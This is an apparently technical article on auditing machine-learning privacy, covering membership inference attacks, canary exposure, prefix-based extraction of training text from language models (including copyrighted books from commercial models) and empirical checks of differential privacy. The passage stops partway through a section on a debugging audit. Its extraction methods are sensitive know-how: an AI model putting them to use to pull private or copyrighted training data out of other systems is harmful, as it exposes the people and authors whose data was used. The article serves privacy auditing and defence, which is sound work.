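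A ratio of 20 may also be too low to meet a strict threshold. In the first example, 0.6% of models trained without the record would reach 3.5. To keep the false positive rate for this record at 0.1%, the tester would have to require a value of about 4.1. The audited model does not reach that value, though about 46% of models trained on the record would.

This version of LiRA is called online because the tester has to train models on the records in question. In an offline version, the tester trains models only on other records and measures how unusual the audited model's output would be for a non-member. The tester then doesn't need to train new models to test a new record.

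LiRA takes a lot of computing, but an auditor can use the same reference models for every record in the pool. Carlini's CIFAR-10 models took six minutes each to train, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours. The attack works just as well if the reference models share no training data with the audited model, so an outsider with similar data could run it too.

### Why the lowest false positive rates matter most

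Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, because average accuracy can hide whether the attack exposes anybody. They compare two hypothetical attacks, each with an average accuracy of 50.05%. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else, so it can expose that 0.1%. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user, so it can't expose anybody.

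The choice of measure changes which attacks look good. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Accuracy is the share of correct guesses when half the records are members. The attack by Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
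|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 59.6% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
| Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 53.5% | 4.7% | 54.5% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

The attack by Long and colleagues is the least accurate of the four on both datasets, but it finds members that the loss threshold cannot. LiRA is only about 4 points more accurate than the loss threshold on CIFAR-10. But with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA would correctly identify 2,100 members and wrongly flag 25 non-members.

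Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can be too high if the attacker has to search a large population. If the 25,000 members were hidden among 25 million other people, that rate would produce 25,000 false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA found 2.2% of the CIFAR-10 members. In the large population, that would mean 550 correct identifications and 250 false ones.

A small gap between training and test accuracy does not rule out this kind of leak. Carlini's image models all classified their training images perfectly, while accuracy on test images was 90% for the CIFAR-10 models and only 65% for the ImageNet models. The CIFAR-10 models had the smaller gap but were easier to attack at low false positive rates. Loss may be a better warning sign than accuracy. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a strong relationship between LiRA's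 success and the ratio of test loss to training loss. A developer can monitor this ratio without training any reference models.

### RMIA: a test with fewer reference models

With only two or four reference models, LiRA has to estimate each mean from one or two values. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed a cheaper alternative called RMIA, the robust membership inference attack. It makes up for the missing models by comparing the record x with many other records z from the same population:

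LR(x, z) = [p(x) / p̄(x)] / [p(z) / p̄(z)]

Here p is the audited model's probability for a record's correct label, and p̄ is the average of that probability over the reference models. The RMIA score is the share of comparison records for which LR is at least γ, a threshold set to 1 or more.

Suppose the audited model gives a record a probability of 97% and the reference models give it an average of 86%. The record's quotient is 1.13. A comparison record with 90% from the audited model and an average of 92% from the reference models has a quotient of 0.98. Dividing the first quotient by the second gives an LR of 1.15, which is above 1, so this comparison counts towards membership. If the same happens for 2,400 of 2,500 comparison records, the score is 0.96. With γ = 1, flagging scores of at least β gives a false positive rate of about 1 − β, so the tester would flag this record at a false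 positive rate of 4% but not at 0.1%.

The average p̄(x) should cover equal numbers of models trained with and without x. Like LiRA, RMIA has an offline version, which trains only models without x and scales up their average to estimate the rest. Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 by ROC-AUC:

| Reference models | RMIA, offline | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online |
|---|---|---|---|
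| 1 | 0.686 | 0.532 | – |
| 2 | 0.701 | 0.544 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.710 | 0.546 | 0.670 |
| 127 offline, 254 online | 0.717 | 0.552 | 0.720 |

With 254 reference models, the online version of RMIA reached a ROC-AUC of 0.723, barely ahead of LiRA, so its main advantage is that it needs less computation. ROC-AUC understates the benefit of using more reference models. Going from 1 to 127 models raised RMIA's ROC-AUC by only 0.03, but the share of members it found at a false positive rate of 0.01% rose from 1.2% to 4.2%. One reference model is enough for comparing training settings, but a final audit should use more.

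Adding comparison records helps less beyond a certain point. In a test with 254 reference models, ROC-AUC was 0.587 with 25 comparison records, 0.683 with 2,500 and 0.692 with 25,000.

Researchers disagree about how well offline LiRA works. Carlini and colleagues reported that it found at most 20% fewer members than the online version at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues got much weaker results with the same code, and note that two other groups did too. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) also reports a large difference between the two versions on CIFAR-10. With seven reference models, LiRA's ROC-AUC was 0.607 online and 0.530 offline, while RMIA reached 0.567 with three. All these scores are well below the best from Zarifzadeh and colleagues, so an attack's published score on a dataset is a poor guide to how well it will work on another model trained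 on the same data.

### The most exposed records

A low rate of successful identifications can hide a few people whose records leak completely. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the dataset and protects everyone else perfectly. It would look almost perfectly private in an evaluation on 50,000 records, because it would raise the true positive rate above the false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points.

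Real models show a milder version of the same problem. On CIFAR-10, the identification rate was 99.9% for the most exposed image but only 63% for the 500 most exposed images as a group. The most exposed images included people labelled "truck", a bird sitting on a car and a boat on land. A model that has not trained on such an image usually predicts a different label, so a confident prediction of the odd label is strong evidence that the image was in the training data.

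Measuring each record's exposure at a false positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of models. Aerni and colleagues instead added 500 canaries to the data, which are records designed to leak as much as the worst real ones (the next section covers them). They trained 64 models, each on data that included a random half of the canaries, and audited each model in turn, using the other 63 as reference models. This gave 32,000 guesses, enough to estimate such low error rates.

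The artificial records have to suit the defence. SELENA, one of the five defences the researchers tested, trains several "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data. It then trains the released model to copy, for each record, the answers of teachers that were not trained on that record. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 13.8% of mislabelled images. When the researchers added a duplicate of each image to the pool, the figure rose to 52.7%, because a teacher that had learned the wrong label from one copy could supply it as the answer for the other. Two versions of another defence learned mainly from unlabelled images, so wrong labels had no effect on them, but the attack identified up to 65% of unusual images taken from a different dataset.

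The earlier evaluations were inadequate because they averaged over ordinary records or used attacks that did not suit the defence. Aerni and colleagues also compared the five defences with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise. Defences with similar test accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD by this measure, even though DP-SGD used too little noise to give a meaningful mathematical guarantee.

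### Language models and the problem of dates

Several early studies reported that membership inference worked well on large language models, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.8. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way these studies chose their data undermines the results. The earlier researchers did not have the models' exact training data, so they used texts from before a model's training cut-off date as members and later texts as non-members. An attack could then succeed by recognising newer topics and vocabulary, without detecting anything the model had memorised. When members and non-members came from the same source and period, the attacks often did barely better than guessing.

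An auditor can check for this mistake by training a classifier to predict membership from the texts alone. If the classifier scores well above 0.5, the two groups differ in some way unrelated to the audited model.

The early attacks were also weak, because training reference models for a language model takes a lot of computation. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to find out what a strong attack could do. They used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained on random samples of up to 50 million texts from C4, a large collection of web text. They trained each model for one pass over its data and increased the amount of data in proportion to the model's size, as is common in practice. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models against each size of model.

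| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every model size, but its ROC-AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved ROC-AUC by only 0.2% in a test on the 140-million-parameter model. LiRA's success varied unevenly with model size, which is hard to explain. But when the researchers trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models consistently leaked more.

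Repeating the training data increased the leak. A model with 44 million parameters scored 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. Another model went from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Longer texts and texts seen late in training also tended to be more exposed.

The results for individual texts were unreliable. For many texts, the chance of a correct identification was close to 50%, and a different random seed could change the result. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not. An author could not rely on such a result to show that a company had trained on a particular article.

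Membership scores also did not predict extraction. None of the 713 real members in that group could realistically be extracted, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it. A model can therefore respond slightly differently to a text it was trained on without being likely to reproduce it.

The study's largest model had about a billion parameters, so the results do not establish how much today's far larger models leak about their pretraining data. Newer work suggests that later training stages can leak much more. *Leaky Students* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a "student" model writes its own answers to training questions and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. Across fifteen student models trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, the best existing attack on each had an average ROC-AUC of 0.614,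 while a new attack reached 0.875.

The existing attacks mostly measured the loss on a fixed reference answer, which the student does not learn to copy in this kind of training. The new attack examines the answers the student itself writes and compares its token probabilities with those of a reference model. Several of the older attacks also improved substantially when *Leaky Students* applied them to the student's own answers. As with Aerni's defences, a test that did not match the training method had made the models look safer than they were. Hiding the token probabilities did not stop the leak.

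When a hospital adapts a public language model to its patient letters, the adaptation stage is the one to test. Testing this stage also takes the least computation, because the reference models can all start from the same public model and repeat only the adaptation, each on a random half of the letters.

### Four toolkits

Four open-source toolkits offer these attacks and differ mainly in what else they cover. All four can run membership inference with access only to the audited model's outputs, although the tester has to know which records were in the training data and usually has to train reference models. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, attacks that also use the model's weights are hardly more effective.

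Privacy Meter comes from the National University of Singapore laboratory that developed RMIA. It includes the statistical framework for comparing attacks introduced in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021). The project description on Ecosyste.ms' *privacy-meter* page lists two further tests. One checks for leakage about records similar but not identical to a training record, and the other estimates what share of a dataset the developer used.

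LeakPro is a Swedish project whose partners include AstraZeneca and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. According to Ecosyste.ms' *LeakPro* page, it combines membership inference with attacks that reconstruct training data from a model's weights or from the updates that participants send in federated learning. It also tests whether synthetic data reveals the real records behind it. The first phase left out generative models. AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2 expands successful AI privacy assessment tool* (2026) lists language models as a priority for the second phase. AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2* project page gives November 2027 as the end of that phase's funding.

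SACRO-ML serves trusted research environments, which are secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential data and staff check every result before it leaves. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts. The first warns researchers about risky settings before training, such as the defaults of a common decision tree program, which allow it to put a single person's record in a group of its own. The second runs attacks on the finished model, including LiRA and tests of whether the model helps someone fill in a missing attribute.

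SACRO-ML also has a "worst-case" membership attack, meant to account for attacks that haven't been invented yet. It trains a classifier on the audited model's outputs using the true list of members, which is more information than a real attacker would have. Smith and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on the risk. This bound is not mathematically guaranteed, because a classifier that uses only these outputs may miss leaks that LiRA finds by comparing each record against its own reference models.

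Meta's PrivacyGuard (Melis et al.) offers LiRA, RMIA and lighter attacks that need no additional models. It also includes extraction tests for language models and a method for turning attack results into a lower bound on epsilon, which a later section explains.

| | Privacy Meter | LeakPro | SACRO-ML | PrivacyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Membership, near-copies of members, share of a dataset used | Membership, reconstruction, synthetic data | Membership, missing attributes | Membership, labels, extraction |
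| Access | Outputs | Outputs, but weights for reconstruction from a model | Outputs; saved predictions are enough for some attacks | Outputs, including token probabilities for language models |
| Language models | GPT-2 example; others need added code | Planned for the second phase | No, classifiers only | Yes |
| Upkeep | 23 proposed code changes in a year | 57 proposed code changes in a year; funded to November 2027 | 21 proposed code changes in a year; version 1.4.0 in July 2025 | Paper in October 2025; packaged version on PyPI |

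The counts of code changes exclude automatic updates and cover roughly the year to August or September 2025. A tester should therefore check each project's recent activity before relying on it. Ecosyste.ms' *sacro-ml* page gives the version date, and testers can install PrivacyGuard from PyPI's *privacyguard-platform* page.

SACRO-ML is a sensible starting point for a classifier trained on a modest table of patient data. Its introductory example runs LiRA with 100 reference models on a breast cancer dataset, and models this small train quickly. PrivacyGuard is currently the better choice for a language model, and LeakPro for federated learning or synthetic data. Privacy Meter suits image classifiers when there is only enough computing time for a few reference models. Its summary report averages results over all records, so a tester looking for the most exposed people has to check the scores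 for individual records.

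## Measuring how much training data can be extracted from a model

An extraction test requires the model to output a training record, or the missing part of one, whereas in membership inference the tester already has the record. The two tests can give opposite results for the same model.

Morris and colleagues trained small language models on web text cut into pieces of 64 tokens. For some of these models, a membership test scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, yet the researchers could extract none of the training texts. Training had made those texts more probable than unseen ones, but not probable enough for the models to generate them.

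The reverse can happen because membership results are usually averages, and one memorised book hardly affects an average over a huge training set. Morris and colleagues predict that if a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as they say current language models have, a simple loss-based membership test will do no better than guessing on the average text. But *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

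### Canaries and exposure

A model may have partly memorised a secret without being ready to write it out. The canary test measures how far this has gone. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Fill the blanks at random and add the sentence to the training data. This is the canary.
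3. Train a model with exactly the settings planned for the final version.
4. Compute the log-perplexity of the canary and of every other way to fill the blanks. Log-perplexity is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sentence, so likelier sentences have lower values.
5. Sort the sentences from likeliest to least likely and note the canary's rank.

The result is the canary's exposure, in bits:

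exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

With a million possible secrets, a canary at rank 1 has an exposure of 19.9 bits, and one at rank 1,000 has about 10. A canary at rank 500,000 has an exposure of 1, which is the expected result if the model has memorised nothing. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses needed by an attacker who tries the most likely secrets first.

In one experiment, the nine-digit canary 281265017 had a log-perplexity of 14.63, the lowest of a billion possibilities. The runner-up, which differed in one digit, had 18.56, so the model assigned the canary about 15 times as high a probability.

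Ranking a billion sentences is slow, so testers usually estimate exposure from a random sample. If 10 out of 10,000 random alternatives are at least as likely as the canary, its exposure is about −log₂(0.001), or 10 bits. If none are, the tester can fit a smooth distribution to the alternatives' log-perplexities and calculate what fraction of it lies below the canary's. The resulting exposure estimate can exceed the formal maximum, and the excess shows how much more likely the canary is than the alternatives.

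A model may not readily generate a secret even when the secret's exposure is high. In the nine-digit experiment, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary began with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a canary study of fine-tuned models, therefore measures recovery separately from exposure. Carlini and colleagues tested how the two are related by searching a space of about a billion possible secrets, following the most probable digits first. The search always recovered the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

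### Choosing the canaries

The maximum exposure depends on how many secrets are possible, so exposures are comparable only for secrets of the same kind. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, a US energy company whose correspondence became public after its collapse. They measured the exposure of ten real secrets and extracted three. They extracted a nine-digit social security number with an exposure of 32 but not a 16-digit credit card number with an exposure of 36, because the maximum is about 30 bits for nine digits and about 53 bits for 16.

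**Repetitions.** The canary should appear about as often as a real secret might. Google trained Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, on the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries made of random words into its training data between 1 and 10,000 times. The canaries inserted least often had negligible exposure. At 10,000 insertions, exposure reached 10, which means the model rated the canary more likely than about 99.9% of the alternatives, but this was still far too low to extract it. By contrast, a translation model trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary after four insertions.

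**Number of canaries.** A canary that the model has not memorised has a 1 in 32 chance of reaching an exposure of 5 by luck. Among 20 such canaries, the chance that at least one does is about 47%. A tester should therefore insert several canaries at each number of repetitions and compare their median exposure with 1.

Canaries approximate the worst case when they look nothing like the rest of the training data, and give a more typical result when they resemble it.

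The uninserted strings that a canary is ranked against have to come from the same random process as the canary. "Mary had a little lamb" would rank above strings of random words in any decent English model, even one that had not trained on it. Training one model without canaries, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* does, is also useful for checking whether the canaries affect performance on the real task.

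The test is useful for choosing between training settings, because two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in what they memorise. Stopping training early does not reliably prevent memorisation. When Carlini and colleagues deliberately trained a model for too long, exposure peaked when the model performed best on test data, before overfitting began.

### The prefix test

A canary has to go in before training. For a finished language model, the usual test uses real text from the training data:

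1. Take a passage of 100 tokens and split it in half.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix.
3. Let it write 50 more by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.
4. Count the passage as extracted if all 50 match the original.

Fifty tokens are about 37 words. Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and developers often report the rate when they release a model.

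The extraction rate depends heavily on the length of the prompt. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The test is also designed for models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models can fill gaps anywhere in a text, and *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests them that way.

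Greedy decoding can miss a passage because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open language model, whose greedy output matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different token and the rest of the text diverged from the original. When the model instead drew each token at random from its 40 most probable choices, as chat products commonly do in some form, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage.

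### Counting the tries

Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. The chance p that the model writes the exact ending is the product of the probabilities of the ending's tokens. A tester can get these token probabilities by feeding in the full passage once, without generating any text. The product falls quickly as the ending gets longer. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, p is about 0.5%.

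An attacker can try more than once. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a passage with p = 1%, the chance over 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes 299 tries.

On 10,000 Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The greedy rate can therefore understate the risk, but it can also overstate it. If the attacker has to be 99.9% sure of success, repeated sampling from Pythia 2.8B needs about 170 tries to match the greedy rate. The two measures can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling.

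The number of tries a test should allow depends on the secret. Someone guessing a credit card number can check each guess elsewhere, so even one success in thousands of tries may do harm. The PrivacyGuard toolkit from Melis and colleagues supports testing with many tries, but only for exact matches.

Exact matching misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that an early Llama model reproduced verbatim 14% of the time. Also counting two slightly altered versions raised the total to 36%. Estimating such totals by sampling can take about 100,000 outputs per passage. The paper's method instead searches for the most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. This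 takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs and gives a lower bound on the total. For OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the method raised the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that earlier estimates of how much training data language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10% of sequences. These averages hide large differences between works. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters and computed p for every window. Coverage is the share of a book's characters that fall inside the ending of at least one window with p above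 a chosen threshold.

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
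| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. For random passages from Books3, the extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6%. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, even at a threshold of 0.1%. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B but 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of similar size. The researchers picked half of the books by hand, partly for their popularity, so the results do not measure the share of all books that a model has memorised.

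Every window starts with 50 tokens of the true text, so high coverage does not by itself mean that a model can reproduce a book from a short prompt. However, when Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the first few words of chapter one of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

Commercial products can also reproduce long texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. Counting only long, nearly exact stretches, the best run for each model recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The runs used different settings, so these figures cannot be used to rank the products. Across eleven books still in copyright, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

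### False alarms

A model's output may match its training data without memorisation, because the model copied the text from the prompt or because the text is easy to guess. Morris and colleagues found that once a training set without duplicates was large enough, their models completed training texts no more often than unseen ones. They argue that the models were generalising at that point.

To estimate how many apparent extractions are false alarms, testers can run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2 32B in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after training ended. When the model had to supply ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of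 the apparent extractions could be false alarms. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%, and the one new passage that matched was later found to have been in the training data.

The unseen passages, or controls, can also set the threshold for calling a passage memorised. For each candidate, the tester computes

(1 + number of controls with at least as high a p) / (number of controls + 1)

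If none of 999 controls reaches the candidate's p, the result is 1/1,000, and the tester can call the passage memorised at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This rate applies to each passage, so testing 10,000 unseen passages would produce about ten false alarms. The controls must also resemble the candidates in everything except whether they were in the training data. The Wikipedia controls were newer than the training passages, which may have made them slightly harder to predict, as in the early membership studies that compared old texts with new ones.

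Controls can also reveal memorisation that the usual thresholds miss. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on, using later books by the same authors as controls. After removing quotations from older works, they set each threshold at the highest p, the probability of reproducing a passage exactly in one try, found in the later book. These thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, and 55.6% still passed when the researchers raised the threshold 100,000-fold. That check is reassuring because a threshold from a single control book has no known false positive rate. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model had at least a 95% chance of reproducing exactly within 100,000 tries. A passage with p = 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for the same chance. An audit should therefore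 report what a model has memorised separately from what someone could realistically extract.

Famous quotations cause a different mistake, because the model has memorised the text from a source other than the book being tested. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, reproduced four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Copyright notices cause the same problem. Before concluding that a model trained on a particular book, a tester should search the web for the matching passages.

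These distinctions affect how far to trust a headline figure. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts every match of five or more consecutive words, far below the usual minimum of about 37. The study also pooled 100 outputs for each excerpt, giving about 100 times as much text as the book. Its prompts contained detailed summaries that could give away the wording, although the researchers removed overlaps of five words or more. Without a control test on books the models were not trained on, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorised. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also reported unbroken matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

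### Capacity in bits per parameter

Extraction tests find only the text that the tester looks for, whereas capacity estimates measure the total amount a model can store. Morris and colleagues got their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random sequences, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. The better a trained model predicts a sequence, the fewer bits are needed to encode it using the model's probabilities. If 104 bits are enough, the model has stored the other 600.

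The researchers added up the stored bits and repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped rising. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra space went unused.

Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and the much lower estimate in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* came from random labels. All these measurements are lower bounds, because a model might store more with longer or better training. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured zero memorization for the largest dataset on several models, because the training runs were too short to compress any sequence below 704 bits.

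At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, some 2,000 times that capacity, so it cannot have memorised most of its data word for word. But 3.6 gigabytes is enough for more than 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, so a capacity estimate cannot rule out that the model has memorised any particular book.

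## Checking a differential privacy guarantee by experiment

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about a single record, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It is a property of a randomized training procedure. If a developer trains many models with a certain record and many without it, the two groups must be hard to tell apart.

A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and every set S of possible results,

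P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under this guarantee, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A result can be anything observable in the finished model, such as a loss below 0.1 on a particular patient's record. e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2 and almost 3,000 when ε is 8. δ has to be very small, because a procedure that published one of the n records, chosen at random, in full could satisfy the definition with a δ of 1/n.

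### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD. Like ordinary training, it uses gradients, which are lists of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would lower the loss. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, describe each step as follows:

1. Put each training record in the batch with a small, fixed probability.
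2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients. If one is longer than a limit c, scale it down to length c. With c = 1, this means multiplying a gradient of length 5 by 0.2.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise in proportion to c.
5. Update the parameters with the noisy sum.

After clipping, one record can change the sum by at most c, and the noise hides a change of that size. The developer then calculates epsilon for the whole run from the amount of noise, the sampling probability and the number of steps.

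More noise lowers epsilon but also lowers accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites CIFAR-10 results of 60% accuracy at an epsilon of about 1, and notes that exceeding 80% took an epsilon of about 8. Models without differential privacy exceed 99%.

### Why a proof still needs a test

The proof covers the algorithm on paper, but the code may differ from it. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Common mistakes include adding too little noise, underestimating how much one record can change a value, and letting private data influence steps that should not depend on it.

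The guarantee may also protect the wrong unit. Suppose a hospital treats each visit as a record and trains with an epsilon of 2. For a patient with ten visits, the standard rule for groups of records guarantees only an epsilon of 20, with a larger delta. An audit that inserts one artificial visit would not reveal this. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), auditors testing a guarantee for whole users therefore often include at least as many copies of each canary as the number of records one user can contribute.

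### From error rates to a lower bound on epsilon

The definition applies to every set of results, including the set of models for which a membership test answers "member". The probability of that answer is the test's true positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the training data and its false positive rate (FPR) if it was not. Differential privacy therefore requires

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

which rearranges to

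ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and delta is 0.00001. Then epsilon is at least ln(0.09999 / 0.001), or about 4.6. An epsilon of 2 would allow a true positive rate of at most 7.39 × 0.1% + 0.001%, or about 0.74%, so the test would refute a developer's claim that epsilon is 2.

Any membership test can supply the rates, but one that identifies a few members confidently usually gives a higher bound than one that does slightly better than chance on everyone. A true positive rate of 60% at a false positive rate of 40% gives a bound of only ln(1.5), or about 0.4. The same argument works for "non-member" answers. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of synthetic data generation, calculates both bounds and uses the larger one.

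### How many models an audit needs

An auditor calculates the true and false positive rates from counts over a limited number of models, so chance affects both rates. Auditors usually replace the measured true positive rate with its lowest plausible value and the measured false positive rate with its highest. They generally get these limits from Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are based on the binomial distribution.

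The table applies this to the example, with equal numbers of models trained with and without the record. Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

| Models in each group | Flagged, with the record | Flagged, without it | Lowest plausible TPR | Highest plausible FPR | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.3 |
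| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 8.2% | 0.56% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 9.4% | 0.18% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 9.8% | 0.12% | 4.4 |

With 100 models in each group, the auditor could not refute an epsilon of 2, although the attack is easily strong enough to do so with more models. The test falls short mainly because false positives are so rare that it takes many models to show how rare they are. Even an attack that made no mistakes on 100 models in each group would only establish that epsilon is at least 3.3.

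### A bug found by training 200,000 models

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the published code for a method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, with an epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of 0.00001. That epsilon was about 30 times better than the previous best.

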